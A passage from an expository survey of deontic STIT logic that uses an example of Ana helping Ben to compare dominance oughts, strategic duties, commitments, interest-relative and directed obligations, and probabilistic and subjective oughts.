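| Later | She waits today and helps tomorrow | 10 |
| Never | She waits today and doesn't help tomorrow | 0 |

Waiting today leaves open two histories, with values 10 and 0, while helping today leads only to 10. Helping today is therefore sure to turn out at least as well as waiting, and the reverse is not true. Helping today thus dominates waiting, so Ana ought to help today.

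This duty is surprising, since Ben would do just as well if Ana came tomorrow. It arises because Ana's own choice tomorrow counts as open today. Under ⊙, the duty is the same whether the bad history depends on her choice or on whether a roof falls in. If help tomorrow were worth 10.1, neither action would dominate the other and she would be free to wait, though the risk that she never helps would be the same.

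The older operator handles this case better. Ana helps today on only one of the two best histories, so it is not true that it ought to be that she helps today. It ought to be that she helps on one day or the other, and if she waits, it ought to be that she helps tomorrow. But as with food and money, she is free to choose only because the two histories are exactly tied.

### Comparing whole strategies

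Horty's remedy is to compare strategies instead of single choices. A strategy specifies the agent's choice at each moment it may lead to. As Pigozzi and van der Torre explain, a strategy picks out a set of histories, just as an action does, so we can rank strategies by dominance too. The agent has a strategic duty to see to it that A if every optimal strategy guarantees A.

Ana has three strategies, each leading to one of the three histories. Helping today and waiting to help tomorrow are each worth 10, and each dominates never helping. Ana therefore has a strategic duty to help on one of the two days, but no duty to help today and no duty to wait. If she waits, then tomorrow the ordinary ⊙ is enough to give her a duty to help, because that is her last chance to do so.

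With strategies, Ana is again free to choose when to help, but only if the two days are equally good. If Ben is hungry, and help today is worth 10 but help tomorrow only 9, the strategy of helping today dominates the others, so she has to help today. To allow her to help a little later than she could, we would also have to mark some strategies as good enough, as we did with actions.

A different problem arises if Ana has endlessly many days on which to help, all equally good. On any given day, waiting is part of an optimal strategy, since she can still help later. She could therefore wait every day, each time making a choice that fits some optimal strategy, and Ben would never get help. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss a person who is obliged to visit a relative and always puts it off, and conclude that every obligation to act should come with a deadline.

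### Professor Procrastinate

A strategic duty assumes that the agent could carry out the whole strategy, but not that the agent will. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tested this with the story of Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, although nothing prevents him.

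In Horty's model, as Pigozzi and van der Torre present it, the professor has four strategies:

| Strategy | Value |
|---|---|
| Accept and write the review | 10 |
| Accept and don't write it | 0 |
| Decline and write it anyway | 4 |
| Decline and don't write it | 5 |

According to possibilism, he should choose now in view of everything he could do later. The best thing he can do is accept and then write the review, so he ought to accept. According to actualism, he should choose in view of what he will in fact do later. If he accepts, he won't write the review, which is the worst result, so he ought to decline.

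Horty represents this disagreement with a field, the part of the tree we consider when comparing strategies. If the field includes the professor's later choices, the only optimal strategy is to accept and write, so he ought to accept. If the field includes only his first choice, accepting may lead to 10 or 0 and declining to 4 or 5. Neither choice dominates the other, so he has no duty to accept.

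But the professor has no duty to decline either, so this isn't quite actualism. With the smaller field, he seems to be gambling on his own later choice, whereas the actualist thinks we already know what he will choose. To get the actualist's answer, we have to remove the history on which the professor accepts and writes the review. Accepting then leads to 0, and declining dominates it. Nothing in the tree gives us a reason to remove that history. As McNamara notes, an open future has several possible continuations, and none of them is *the* actual one.

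Whether Ana may wait depends on which side of the dispute is right. If she would never get round to helping tomorrow, the actualist says she ought to help today, since waiting would leave Ben with nothing. Comparing single choices using ⊙ gives the same answer. But it gives that answer even if Ana always does what she plans to do, in which case she doesn't need to help today.

Actualism makes it too easy to escape a duty. The professor would have to accept if he were more diligent, and it seems wrong that laziness should excuse him. McNamara has a similar worry about inferring obligations from someone's future misconduct. If a man is going to kill his mother, we could infer that he ought to kill her gently, even though he can avoid killing her. Possibilism, by contrast, ignores how the professor will actually behave. If he accepts today, as he ought to under possibilism, and then behaves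 as he always does, the review never appears, and the editor would have been better off with a refusal.

Bartha discusses a related case from Héctor-Neri Castañeda. Mary has to tell the manager by 8:45 if she isn't going to open the office by 9:00. At 8:45 she is at home with a sick child, so it seems she ought to call. But on Bartha's account, we can infer an unconditional duty to call only if she can no longer open the office in time, and perhaps she still could. He hopes a definition based on strategies would solve this.

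Helpers are often in Mary's position. If Ana isn't going to come tomorrow, she should tell Ben today so that he can make other plans, even if she could still come. It seems best to accept both her duty to come and her duty to warn him. What she owes Ben depends on what she can do, as the possibilist holds, but a decent plan for today also has to allow for what she will actually do.

### Helping at some time

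We can also write the duty to help at some time directly into the formula, without comparing strategies. Logicians call an obligation to bring something about at some unspecified time an achievement obligation. *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* (Lorini 2013) adds operators for the past and future to stit logic and uses them to define one person's commitment to another. Van Berkel credits this work with the first complete set of axioms for temporal stit logic with branching time.

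Let "Sometime" mean "now or at some later moment", let "Always" mean "now and at every later moment", and let v mean "Ana does not fulfil her commitment to Ben". Ana is committed to Ben to see to it that A when:

□(¬Sometime[Ana cstit: A] → Always v) ∧ ¬[Ana cstit: A]

The first part means that on every history where Ana never sees to it that A, her commitment to Ben stays unfulfilled. The second part means that she isn't already seeing to it that A. Once she does, she has discharged the commitment. Help she gave before she made the commitment doesn't count.

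In the example with two days, v is true throughout the history on which Ana never helps. If she waits today, she is still committed to helping Ben, but she breaks no commitment by waiting. If she helps today, she fulfills the commitment. The formula contains no values, so her freedom to wait doesn't depend on the two days being equally good, and the formula can't express that it would be kinder to come today.

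Lorini derives a principle about partial fulfilment that is useful for larger amounts of help. If Ana is committed to bringing food and paying the bill, and she is now bringing food, she is still committed to paying the bill. He also lists as a theorem that a commitment to "A and B" implies a commitment to each. This can't be right as stated, because while Ana is bringing food, she is still committed to the pair, but the second part of the definition of commitment is false for food alone. The theorem holds only if she has not yet started on either.

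Lorini also proves that if Ana is committed to helping Ben, then at some later point she either helps him or is still committed to it. He assumes that nothing else cancels the commitment, though he grants that in real life the other person may cancel it. In his example, a conference chair can reassign articles that a committee member has agreed to review.

Because the commitment has no deadline, Ana can't definitely break it while she can still help. It is settled that she has failed Ben only if helping becomes impossible, for example because he has died. Lorini proposes, as future work, adding operators for "until" and "before". Ana would then wrong Ben if she didn't help before a certain condition became true, such as his running out of food. For a man with an empty larder, that deadline would be the important part of the duty.

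A commitment of this kind fits a promise to Ben better than it fits the general duty of beneficence, because Ana can discharge it with a single act. One meal doesn't discharge a duty to contribute substantially to people in need over the long run. We could write a separate commitment for each year or each person, but then we would have to decide how many there are, which is part of what an imperfect duty leaves open.

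## Whose duty it is and whose good counts

Ana's promise to help Ben involves particular people in several ways. The duty is hers and not Carl's, she owes it to Ben, and what is good for Ben may be bad for her. The word "agent-relative" can refer to any of these, and a logic can represent one of them without the others:

- A duty belongs to a particular agent, so Ana may have a duty to help when Carl has none.
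- The value of an outcome depends on whose good we consider.
- An agent owes a duty to a particular person, who can complain if the agent fails in it.

Horty's logic represents only whose duty it is. Each history has one value, the same for everyone, and ⊙ has no place for the person to whom the duty is owed. Duties can still differ between agents because, as *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* points out, different agents have different choices. In the original example, Ana and Carl face the same six histories with the same values, but Ana ought to bring food or give money, while Carl ought to see to nothing beyond what is settled.

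### "It is Ana's obligation that Ben be fed"

"It ought to be that Ben eats" assigns no duty to anyone, while "Ana ought to see to it that Ben eats" requires Ana to act. McNamara (2004), in *Agential obligation as non-agential personal obligation plus agency*, argues for an intermediate case, in which it is Ana's obligation that Ben be fed. This obligation is personal because Ana is potentially responsible if Ben goes hungry. But it is not an obligation to do anything, and somebody else can fulfil it.

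He takes an example from Krogh and Herrestad. A manager has an obligation that the company's board receive a financial statement every month. A keen assistant sends the statement without asking, which fulfills the manager's obligation although the manager has done nothing, not even delegated the task. Similarly, a parent may have an obligation that her child do homework, and be lucky enough to have a child who does it unprompted.

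If all obligations were obligations to do something oneself, nobody could fulfil anyone else's. Since the assistant seems to fulfil the manager's, McNamara concludes that some obligations are of another kind. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because we could give a more complicated account of what it is to fulfil an obligation. We could also say that the manager's real obligation is to send the statement if nobody else does. McNamara replies that this too is an obligation to be a certain way, which one can sometimes satisfy without acting.

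He also thinks that people can be obligated to have virtues. Someone who is cooperative by nature, without effort, already fulfils an obligation to be cooperative, and it is hard to find an action that this obligation requires of him. The same could be true of an obligation to be kind.

To define the personal obligation, McNamara uses a sentence d, which means that no demand on Ana is outstanding, and an operator PR. PR A is true when A holds in every world consistent with Ana's present abilities and disabilities. Then:

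OB A if and only if PR(d → A)

In other words, it is Ana's obligation that A if all the demands on her can be satisfied only in worlds where A is true. This resembles Bartha's older definition of obligation as the avoidance of wrongdoing, except that A doesn't have to describe anything Ana does. To represent an obligation to act, McNamara adds an operator BA, "Ana brings it about that", inside the obligation:

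OB(BA A)

Whatever Ana brings about is true, so OB(BA A) implies OB A. The reverse doesn't hold, because a neighbour might feed Ben. "Ought to do" is therefore a special case of a personal "ought to be". Belnap takes the opposite view, that the object of every obligation is an agentive sentence.

The two kinds of obligation also require different abilities. McNamara assumes that Ana's abilities are consistent with all the demands on her being satisfied, but not that she can bring this about. His example is a man who has left the last step of a project to an assistant. Similarly, it can be Ana's obligation that Ben be fed even when she is abroad and only Carl can feed him. The operator ⊙ can't represent this obligation, because it implies that Ana can guarantee the result.

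BA is also weaker than cstit in a way that removes Ross's paradox for what Ana must do, but not for what must be so. If Ana brings it about that Ben eats, it doesn't follow that she brings it about that he eats or someone robs him. Her obligation to bring about the first therefore doesn't imply an obligation to bring about the second. But OB obeys the laws of standard deontic logic in McNamara's basic system, so if it is Ana's obligation that Ben eat, it is also her obligation that Ben eat or someone rob him.

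McNamara's definition of an obligation to act has the same form as the Meinong-Chisholm analysis. He notes that Horty's objections don't readily apply to it, because McNamara's "ought" is personal. In the case of the collapsed house, however, the definition avoids the bad advice because it doesn't rank anything. Ana ought to dig only if digging is already among the demands on her, which the definition takes as given and Horty tries to derive.

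Both accounts are useful when Carl may or may not come to help Ben. ⊙ requires Ana to go, since Ben will be in trouble if neither of them does. If she stays at home and Carl comes, her obligation that Ben be fed is still fulfilled. But she risked Ben going without dinner, and we need ⊙ to explain what she did wrong. If Ben were her child, people would rightly criticise her for taking that risk.

### "Ought for Ana" and "ought for Ana to see to it"

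Stit logicians have a similar pair of operators. Van Berkel and Lyon (2021), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, read ⊗ᵢA as "it ought to be the case for agent i that A". They distinguish this from the stronger "agent i ought to see to it that A", which they identify with Horty's dominance ought. *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021) illustrates the weaker operator with an apartment door. It ought to be the case for the agent that the door is open if the door is open in the worlds ideal for that agent, whether or not the agent is the one who opens it.

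How close ⊗ comes to an ordinary duty depends on what we think "ought" implies about "can". Van Berkel and Lyon formalise several answers, which differ when more than one person could feed Ben. Let A be "Ben eats".

| What ⊗A implies for Ana | Only Ana can feed Ben | Ana can, but Carl may do it anyway | Only Carl can feed Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Possibility:** ◇A | True | True | True |
| **Ability:** ◇[Ana cstit: A] | True | True | False |
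| **Refraining:** ◇[Ana cstit: ¬[Ana cstit: A]] | True | True | True |
| **Control:** ◇[Ana cstit: A] ∧ ◇[Ana cstit: ¬A] | True | False | False |

In Horty's logic, an agent ought to do something only if she is able to do it. If we require only that the outcome be possible, it can be Ana's obligation that Ben eat even when only Carl can feed him, as on McNamara's account. Someone who can't feed Ben refrains from feeding him whatever she chooses, so refraining doesn't make sense as a requirement on its own.

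Control is too strict a requirement for this kind of obligation. If Carl might feed Ben anyway, Ana can't guarantee that Ben goes hungry, so under this requirement it couldn't be her obligation that he eat. She would escape the obligation merely because somebody else might feed him. Control is more reasonable if the obligation is that Ana herself feed Ben, because she can guarantee either that she does or that she doesn't.

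Van Berkel and Lyon also formalise a weaker principle, on which an obligation implies only that the agent *ought* to be able to fulfil it. This fits the case of a father who has drunk too much to drive his injured daughter to hospital. He can't drive her safely now, but he ought to be able to.

### Letting values differ between people

The account so far does not distinguish what is good for Ben from what is good for Ana. In his review *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Bartha objects that assigning a single value to each history assumes that each person's welfare coincides with the welfare of society. He thinks only a utilitarian could justify this assumption. One sign of a problem is that the bookie loses when the gambler wins. Another is Horty's theorem that if a group's collective choice is optimal, each member's part in it is optimal too, which seems to rule out conflicts between individual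 and collective welfare.

Bartha would remedy this by letting the ranking of histories vary between agents or groups. He would also replace numbers with preference orderings that may leave some histories unranked. Stit logic could then represent contractarian theories of ethics, which start from the separate interests of the parties to an agreement.

Kooi and Tamminga (2006), in *Conflicting Obligations in Multi-agent Deontic Logic*, take up the main part of this suggestion. Their operator represents sentences of the form "in the interest of group F, group G ought to see to it that A". We can write it as:

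⊙^F[G cstit: A]

Murakami's result already allowed each agent to have a private ranking, but here the people who act can differ from the people whose good counts. Either group may consist of one person.

Tamminga (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-agent Deontic Logic*, sets out the ordering of actions. Group G's actions are the combinations of its members' choices, and its states are the combinations of choices by everyone outside G. The ordering is the same as Horty's, except that it uses F's ranking of histories instead of the common one. G's duties follow from the ordering as they do in Horty's account.

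The utility of a history for a group F is the mean of its utilities for the members of F. If F includes everybody, each history has a single value, as in Horty's logic.

### A parent and a child

Suppose that a parent can either help her child or not, and that nobody else has a choice. The values are again illustrative.

| | For the parent | For the child | Mean for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The parent helps** | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
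| **The parent doesn't help** | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

There is only one state, so we can compare the numbers directly. In her own interest, the parent ought not to help, because 5 is more than 2. In the child's interest she ought to help, because 9 is more than 0. In the interest of both she ought to help as well, because 5.5 is more than 2.5. With H for "the parent helps", all of these are true at once:

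- ⊙^parent[parent cstit: ¬H]
- ⊙^child[parent cstit: H]
- ⊙^both[parent cstit: H]

They don't contradict each other, since they concern different interests. But the parent can't both help and not help, and the logic doesn't determine which interest binds her. An egoist and a devoted parent could agree on all the formulas and still disagree about what to do.

Adding the principle that a parent must do whatever is in her child's interest would demand too much, because she would have to accept any loss, however large, for any gain to the child, however small. Requiring her to act in their joint interest may demand too little. Suppose that helping is worth 0 to the parent and 4 to the child, while not helping is still worth 5 and 0. The mean is 2 if she helps and 2.5 if she doesn't, so in their joint interest she ought not to help. Yet many people would expect a parent to make that sacrifice.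 She would have to help if the child's good counted twice, since the weighted mean would be 8/3 for helping and 5/3 for not helping, but the plain mean gives everyone in the group equal weight.

A parent's special duty is also supposed to favour her own child over others. Suppose that, with the same sacrifice, she could instead help another child, who would gain slightly more.

| | Parent | Own child | Other child | Mean for all three | Mean for parent and own child |
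|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helps her own child** | 2 | 9 | 0 | 3.67 | 5.5 |
| **Helps the other child** | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| **Helps neither** | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 2.5 |

In the interest of all three, she ought to help the other child, but in the interest of herself and her own child, she ought to help her own. The second answer sounds more like a parent's duty, but it would be the same even if the other child stood to gain 1,000, because that child's good doesn't count at all. Neither choice of group models a parent who favours her own child within reasonable limits.

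The operator also doesn't represent the fact that she is a parent. A neighbour with the same choices, burdens and benefits would have exactly the same duties in the child's interest. To capture a parent's special duty, we would need a further rule about whose interests create duties for whom and how much weight those interests have.

Tamminga instead reads the rankings as "extrinsic" preferences, which result from judging for reasons that one thing is better than another, rather than as unreasoned likings. A tired parent may then prefer to help, all things considered, although she would enjoy staying in bed, and her own ranking would require her to help. But the ranking from which we derive her duty would already include her judgement about what she should do.

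### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose Ana and Carl are each moving house and must decide at the same time whether to help the other. Each starts with 1, loses 1 by helping, and gains 2 if helped. The table gives Ana's result first.

| | Carl helps Ana | Carl doesn't help |
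|---|---|---|
| **Ana helps Carl** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana doesn't help** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Moral conflicts between groups of agents* (2008), a later paper by Kooi and Tamminga, treats the two people both as individuals and as a pair, and considers the interests of each. If we do the same here, Ana ought not to help in her own interest, because by not helping she gets 3 instead of 2 if Carl helps, and 1 instead of 0 if he doesn't. In the interest of the pair, she ought to help, because this makes their mean 2 instead of 1.5 if Carl helps, and 1.5 instead of 1 if he doesn't. Acting together in their joint interest, they ought to see to it that both help. If each instead acts in his or her own interest, both get 1 instead of 2. This is the kind of case that Bartha missed in Horty's logic.

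The result for the pair depends on the numbers as well as the structure of the dilemma. If someone who receives help without giving any ends up with 5 instead of 3, the pair's mean is 2.5 when only one of them helps and 2 when both do. Ana then ought to help in the interest of the pair only if Carl doesn't. Neither of her actions dominates the other, and since she chooses without knowing what he will do, her duty to help disappears.

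Tamminga also connects permissions with Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no player could do better by changing only their own action. His language includes conditional permissions, such as "if Carl doesn't help, then in her own interest Ana may refuse to help". He proves that an outcome is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player, in their own interest, may play their part if the others play theirs. With the values in the table, the only equilibrium is the outcome where nobody helps.

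His notion of permission is stricter than optimality because it permits an action only if that action is at least as good as every alternative in every state. In the original example, food is better if Carl pays the bill and money is better if he buys groceries, so Ana would have no unconditional permission to bring food or to give money. She would only have conditional permissions to bring food if Carl pays the bill and to give money if he buys groceries. If she has to choose before she knows what Carl does, these permissions help her less than the latitude formula did.

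### When duties conflict

Kooi and Tamminga use "moral code" for the interest by which we judge an action. Two obligations conflict if it is impossible to fulfil both. According to a summary of *Moral conflicts between groups of agents*, a single group can't face a conflict under a single code. Suppose Ana ought, in Ben's interest, to see to it that A and ought also, in his interest, to see to it that B. Then she ought to see to it that A and B, and since "ought" implies "can", she can do both.

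With two codes, even one person can face a conflict. In the interest of the pair, Ana ought to help Carl move, but in her own interest she ought not to. Under a single code, a conflict requires two groups with a member in common, because by the independence of agents, groups with no members in common can always carry out their actions together.

For example, Carl has ingredients for Ben's dinner and can take them to Ana's kitchen or to Dora's. At the same moment, Ana and Dora each decide whether to be ready to cook. Ben eats only if the person who receives the ingredients is ready. Ana and Carl can together guarantee Ben's dinner only if Carl goes to Ana's kitchen and Ana is ready, and this dominates everything else they could do together. Likewise, Dora and Carl can guarantee it only if Carl goes to Dora's and Dora is ready. So in Ben's interest, Ana and Carl ought to see to it that Carl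 goes to Ana's, and Dora and Carl ought to see to it that he goes to Dora's, but he can't do both.

Everyone is trying to serve Ben's good. The conflict arises because each pair assesses its actions as if it couldn't rely on the third person. Either plan would serve Ben equally well, so the three of them need to agree on one.

### Owing help to someone

Acting in someone's interest is different from owing that person something. Suppose Ana promises Ben that she will drive his sister Dora to hospital. The drive is good for Dora, but Ana owes it to Ben, who can release her from the promise. If he does, the drive is still in Dora's interest, but Ana no longer owes it to Ben. The operator for interests can't express this change.

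Logicians call an obligation owed to a particular person a directed obligation. *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Liu, Marra and colleagues, 2021) collects the papers of the DEON 2020 conference, whose special theme was norms in social perspective. The editors observe that a single normative code or one person's attitudes often can't explain an obligation. Among the papers, *The Manchester Twins* by Frijters and De Coninck is about conflicts between directed obligations, and van Berkel and Lyon present stit logics that mark who has an obligation but not to whom they owe it.

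Stit logic can represent the creditor too. Lorini's commitments already do so, because they use a sentence that means that Ana hasn't fulfilled her commitment to Ben. We can adapt Bartha's older definition in the same way by replacing "Ana does wrong" with "Ana wrongs Ben":

□(¬[Ana dstit: A] → Ana wrongs Ben)

This helps with Ana's incompatible promises to Ben and Dora, which made everything obligatory under Bartha's original definition. With a separate sentence for each creditor, it is settled that she wrongs at least one of them, but neither wrong is settled individually. She therefore owes each of them help without owing them everything else. If she helps Ben, she wrongs Dora and owes Dora an apology.

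Directed obligations also distinguish the parent from the neighbour. The parent owes her child help, and the neighbour may not, even if help from either would do the child equal good and burden the helper equally. The logic can represent the parent's special duty but doesn't explain where it comes from, because we have to specify in the model that the parent would wrong the child by not helping and that the neighbour wouldn't.

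The general duty of beneficence is harder to represent in this way. If Ana has a duty to help some people in need but may choose whom, there may be no particular person she wrongs by choosing someone else. ⊙ can still represent a duty to help at least one of them, because ⊙ doesn't require a creditor.

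## Help that may fail

In stit logic, an agent sees to something only if the agent's choice guarantees it, and few real attempts to help come with that guarantee. McNamara bases two objections on this in *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*, one about what people have done and one about what they ought to do.

The objection about what people have done uses the case of a gunman. He fires at someone and hits him, though a random gust of wind could have knocked the bullet off target. No choice of his guaranteed the hit, so he didn't see to it that the victim was hit, in the sense of either cstit or dstit. McNamara says this "smacks of getting away with murder". Helpers lose credit in the same way. Suppose Ben falls into a river, Ana throws him a rope, and he uses it to climb out. If a gust could have carried the rope away, she didn't see to it that he got out.

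In his objection about duties, McNamara imagines that he has to be somewhere and can get there only by driving. At many junctions, another driver could run a red light and kill him. He can rule this out only by staying at home, so driving doesn't dominate staying at home, and on Horty's account he has no duty to keep the appointment. Other people could stop us from meeting a great many of our obligations, so he concludes that there will be far too few dominance oughts.

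### A duty to try

Part of the duty to help survives these objections. Suppose that throwing the rope yields 10 if it reaches Ben and 0 if it misses, and that doing nothing yields 0. Only Ana has a choice, so there is one state. Throwing is never worse than doing nothing and may be better, so it dominates. Ana therefore ought to throw the rope. But she has no duty to see to it that Ben gets out, because throwing leaves open a history on which he doesn't.

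So far this is a sensible description of Ana's position. She has to try, and if she throws well and misses, she has still done her duty. But suppose a failed throw also loses her a good rope, so that throwing yields 10 or −1 while doing nothing still yields 0. Neither option then dominates the other, so Ana no longer has a duty even to try.

| | A miss yields 0 | A miss yields −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ought it to be that Ben gets out? | Yes | Yes |
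| Dominance: ought Ana to throw the rope? | Yes | No |
| Dominance: ought Ana to see to it that Ben gets out? | No | No |
| Meinong-Chisholm: ought Ana to throw the rope? | Yes | Yes |
| Meinong-Chisholm: ought Ana to see to it that Ben gets out? | No | No |

The ought-to-be operator gives a better result here. Ben gets out on the best history, so it ought to be that he gets out, however bad a miss would be. His getting out is the aim of Ana's attempt, and it remains the aim even though she may fail or lose a rope. ⊙ covers only what Ana can guarantee, so it can't express this aim. The Meinong-Chisholm analysis also keeps her duty to throw, but only because it ignores the risk, as it did in the collapsed house.

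### Adding chances

The obvious repair is to take the odds into account. If the rope reaches Ben with probability 0.99 and a miss yields −1, the expected value of throwing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1 = 9.89. That is far more than 0, so an "ought" based on expected value requires Ana to throw, as it would whenever the chance of success was above 1/11, or about 9%.

Bartha extends Horty's account by adding probabilities, but only for well-understood chance mechanisms such as coin tosses and dice. He distinguishes mechanisms that operate whatever the agent does from those she sets off herself.

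If somebody tosses a coin whether or not the agent bets, the toss works like another agent's simultaneous choice, and "heads" and "tails" become two of the agent's states. We can treat the wind the same way if it blows or stays calm regardless of what Ana does. Then, on the calm histories where she does nothing, the rope would have reached Ben if she had thrown it. This also makes the gunman case less troubling. Cstit still implies that he didn't see to the hit, but we can add that, given the calm air, firing guaranteed it and not firing would have prevented it.

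If the agent tosses the coin only when she bets, the results of the toss can't serve as states, because the histories where she declines contain no toss. Bartha instead assigns each outcome a chance given each action. Ana's aim is the same kind of case, since it can be good or bad only if she throws.

An outcome such as "Ben gets out" may contain histories with different values, depending, for example, on how soon he is treated afterwards. Bartha allows for this by comparing ranges. One action is at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high, whichever history we pick from each outcome. In his example, a bet on a fair coin is worth at least 9 if the agent wins and at least 2 if the agent loses, while not betting is worth 5. The bet has no exact expected value, but it is worth at least 5.5, so the agent ought to bet. Similarly, if getting out is worth between 8 and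 10 to Ben, throwing is worth between 7.91 and 9.89, and Ana ought to throw.

Both parts of the extension help with the earlier problem in which Ana had no duty to give Ben a painkiller before digging him out. Digging with the painkiller has value 11 if the roof holds and 1 if it falls, while digging without it has value 10 or 0. If the roof holds with probability p either way, the expected values are 10p + 1 and 10p, so she ought to give him the painkiller whatever p is. If the roof holds or falls independently of what she does, the two cases become separate states, and digging with the painkiller is better by dominance alone.

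As long as every possible outcome has some chance of happening, Ana has every duty under this "ought" that she has under ⊙, and she may have more. Bartha therefore regards Horty's logic as a weak decision theory that we can strengthen in several ways.

Bartha also considers what to do when nobody knows the probabilities. One rule, maximin, is to choose the action with the best worst outcome. On its own, it can permit a dominated action, so he applies it only where neither of two actions dominates the other. He doesn't endorse the rule, and duties to help show why one might not. In the collapsed house, maximin sensibly requires Ana to pass Ben food and water instead of risking his life. At the river, if a miss yields −1, it requires her to do nothing, since the worst result of doing nothing is 0. Maximin works well when the safe option is a decent one, but at the river the safe option is to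 let Ben drown so that Ana is sure of keeping her rope.

Appealing to expected value doesn't fully meet McNamara's objection because, as he points out, he knows no numerical probabilities for his journey. He thinks that in ordinary cases people rely on something more than dominance, or something else altogether, without using expected value. He adds that this is a challenge for decision theory in general, not just for Horty.

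But Ana often needs only a rough idea of the odds. Suppose keeping her appointment is worth 10, a fatal crash −1,000 and staying at home 0. Driving has the higher expected value if the chance of a crash is below 10/1,010, or just under 1%. She can be confident that the chance is lower than that without knowing the exact figure. A harder problem for Bartha's extension is that a car journey doesn't have known odds, as a coin toss does. To apply the extension to most kinds of help, we have to take probabilities from past experience or from what the helper believes.

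### Two unlabelled boxes

Help can also fail because the helper doesn't know something that is already settled. Ben needs a medicine. One of two unlabelled boxes contains it, the other contains sugar pills, and Ana has time to give him only one box. The medicine is in the left box, but Ana can't tell. Getting the medicine is worth 10 to Ben, and getting the sugar pills is worth 0.

Horty posed three such puzzles about betting on a hidden coin. The puzzles differ in what the agent gets by not betting, and we can reproduce them by changing what Ana can do instead of choosing a box.

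| Alternative to giving a box | Its value | What Ana ought to do under ⊙ |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | Give the left box |
| Give a weaker remedy from a labelled jar | 5 | Give the left box |
| Give the same medicine from a labelled bottle | 10 | Give the left box or the bottle |

The version with the weaker remedy matches the earlier coin puzzle. Ana knows she ought to give one of the boxes, but she may well pick the wrong one.

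Ana has no duty to use the labelled bottle, because the left box contains the same medicine and giving it is also optimal. This is a problem, since it would be foolish to pick a box when the bottle is certain to contain what Ben needs.

If the alternative is to do nothing, Ana knows that she ought to see to it that Ben gets the medicine. She can do this in the causal sense, because one of her choices is to give him the left box. But she can't do it knowingly, so knowing this duty doesn't help her choose a box.

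### Action types

Horty and the philosopher Eric Pacuit responded by adding action types to stit logic. An action type is a kind of action that can be performed at many moments, and an action token is one performance of it at one moment. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) gives the example of opening a window, which is a type, and opening one's bedroom window at 8 a.m. on a Monday, which is a token.

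A choice in ordinary stit logic is a token, because it is a set of histories through one moment. If the medicine is in the left box, Ana is at one moment, and if it is in the right box, she is at another. Giving the left box is a different choice at each moment but the same type of action. It leads to a value of 10 if the medicine is in the left box and 0 if it is in the right. Since Ana can't tell which moment she is at, she can choose between types of action but can't base her choice of token on where the medicine is.

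Horty uses types to define an operator for knowingly seeing to something. He then bases a new "ought" on what the agent can knowingly do, which solves all three puzzles.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept that the solution works but object to two of its requirements. First, the models have to represent ignorance as a relation between whole moments, so an agent can't know which of her available actions she is performing. Ana could hand over the left box without knowing, in the sense of the ordinary knowledge operator, that she was doing so. Second, the models have to offer the same types at any two moments that the agent can't tell apart. This is natural, but they argue that the language can't express it without infinitely many axioms. When they wrote in 2019, it was an open question whether adding names for types to the language would allow a finite list of axioms.

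### Objective and subjective oughts

Instead of using types, Broersen and Ramírez Abarca represent what Ana can't distinguish as a relation between moment-history pairs. She can't tell a history on which she gives the left box with the medicine inside from one on which she gives the left box with sugar pills inside. She can tell both from a history on which she gives the right box, because she knows which box she is giving.

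For each of her choices, we can then collect the histories at another moment that she can't tell apart from those in the choice. This set is called the choice's epistemic cluster at that moment. We can use it in place of an action type without adding anything to the language.

The subjective "ought", ⊙ₛ, uses a different ordering of choices from the objective ⊙. In the later version by Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, which includes Horty's states, one choice is subjectively at least as good as another if its cluster is at least as good in every state at every moment that the agent can't rule out. Ana subjectively ought to see to it that A if every subjectively optimal choice guarantees A at all of those moments.

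For the boxes, we can compare the choices row by row:

| | Medicine in the left box | Medicine in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| **Give the left box** | 10 | 0 |
| **Give the right box** | 0 | 10 |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 |
| **Give the weaker remedy** | 5 | 5 |
| **Use the labelled bottle** | 10 | 10 |

If the bottle is available, it dominates both boxes, so Ana subjectively ought to use it. If the weaker remedy is the only alternative to the boxes, it is incomparable with each box, and she has no subjective duty to give a box or to give the remedy.

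If the only alternative is to do nothing, giving either box dominates it. So Ana subjectively ought to give one box or the other, but she has no subjective duty to give the left box in particular or to see to it that Ben gets the medicine. This is the right result. In the matching coin puzzle, however, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list not betting among the subjectively optimal actions. That seems to be a slip, because by their definition betting on either side dominates not betting. The point matters for duties to help, because if doing nothing were subjectively optimal, Ana would be free to leave both boxes on the shelf. The short paper from 2018 avoids the problem by giving the agent only the two bets.

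Subjective oughts have two properties that make them suitable for guiding action:

- ⊙ₛ[Ana cstit: A] → ◇Know A
- ⊙ₛ[Ana cstit: A] → Know □⊙ₛ[Ana cstit: A]

Here "Know A" means that Ana knows that A. In this logic, she knows only what her own choice guarantees, so ◇Know A means that she can knowingly see to it that A. The second principle means that she knows her subjective duties and knows that they are settled. Neither principle holds in general for the objective "ought", and neither the objective nor the subjective "ought" implies the other.

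Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove their axioms sound and complete for models that may give a history one value for objective duties and another for subjective ones. They admit that using two values has no philosophical basis. They do it for the completeness proof, and the solutions to the puzzles don't depend on it.

The subjective "ought" still depends on dominance, so it is as sensitive to small differences in value as ⊙ was. Suppose the labelled bottle is at a neighbour's flat and fetching it delays Ben's treatment slightly, so using it is worth 9.9. Using the bottle no longer dominates guessing between the boxes, because the right guess would be worth 10. Ana therefore loses her duty to fetch the bottle, although guessing might leave Ben with sugar pills. The subjective "ought" also gives Ana no duty to throw the rope. She already knows everything relevant that is settled in that case,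 and throwing, worth 10 or −1, is still incomparable with doing nothing.

### What the helper believes

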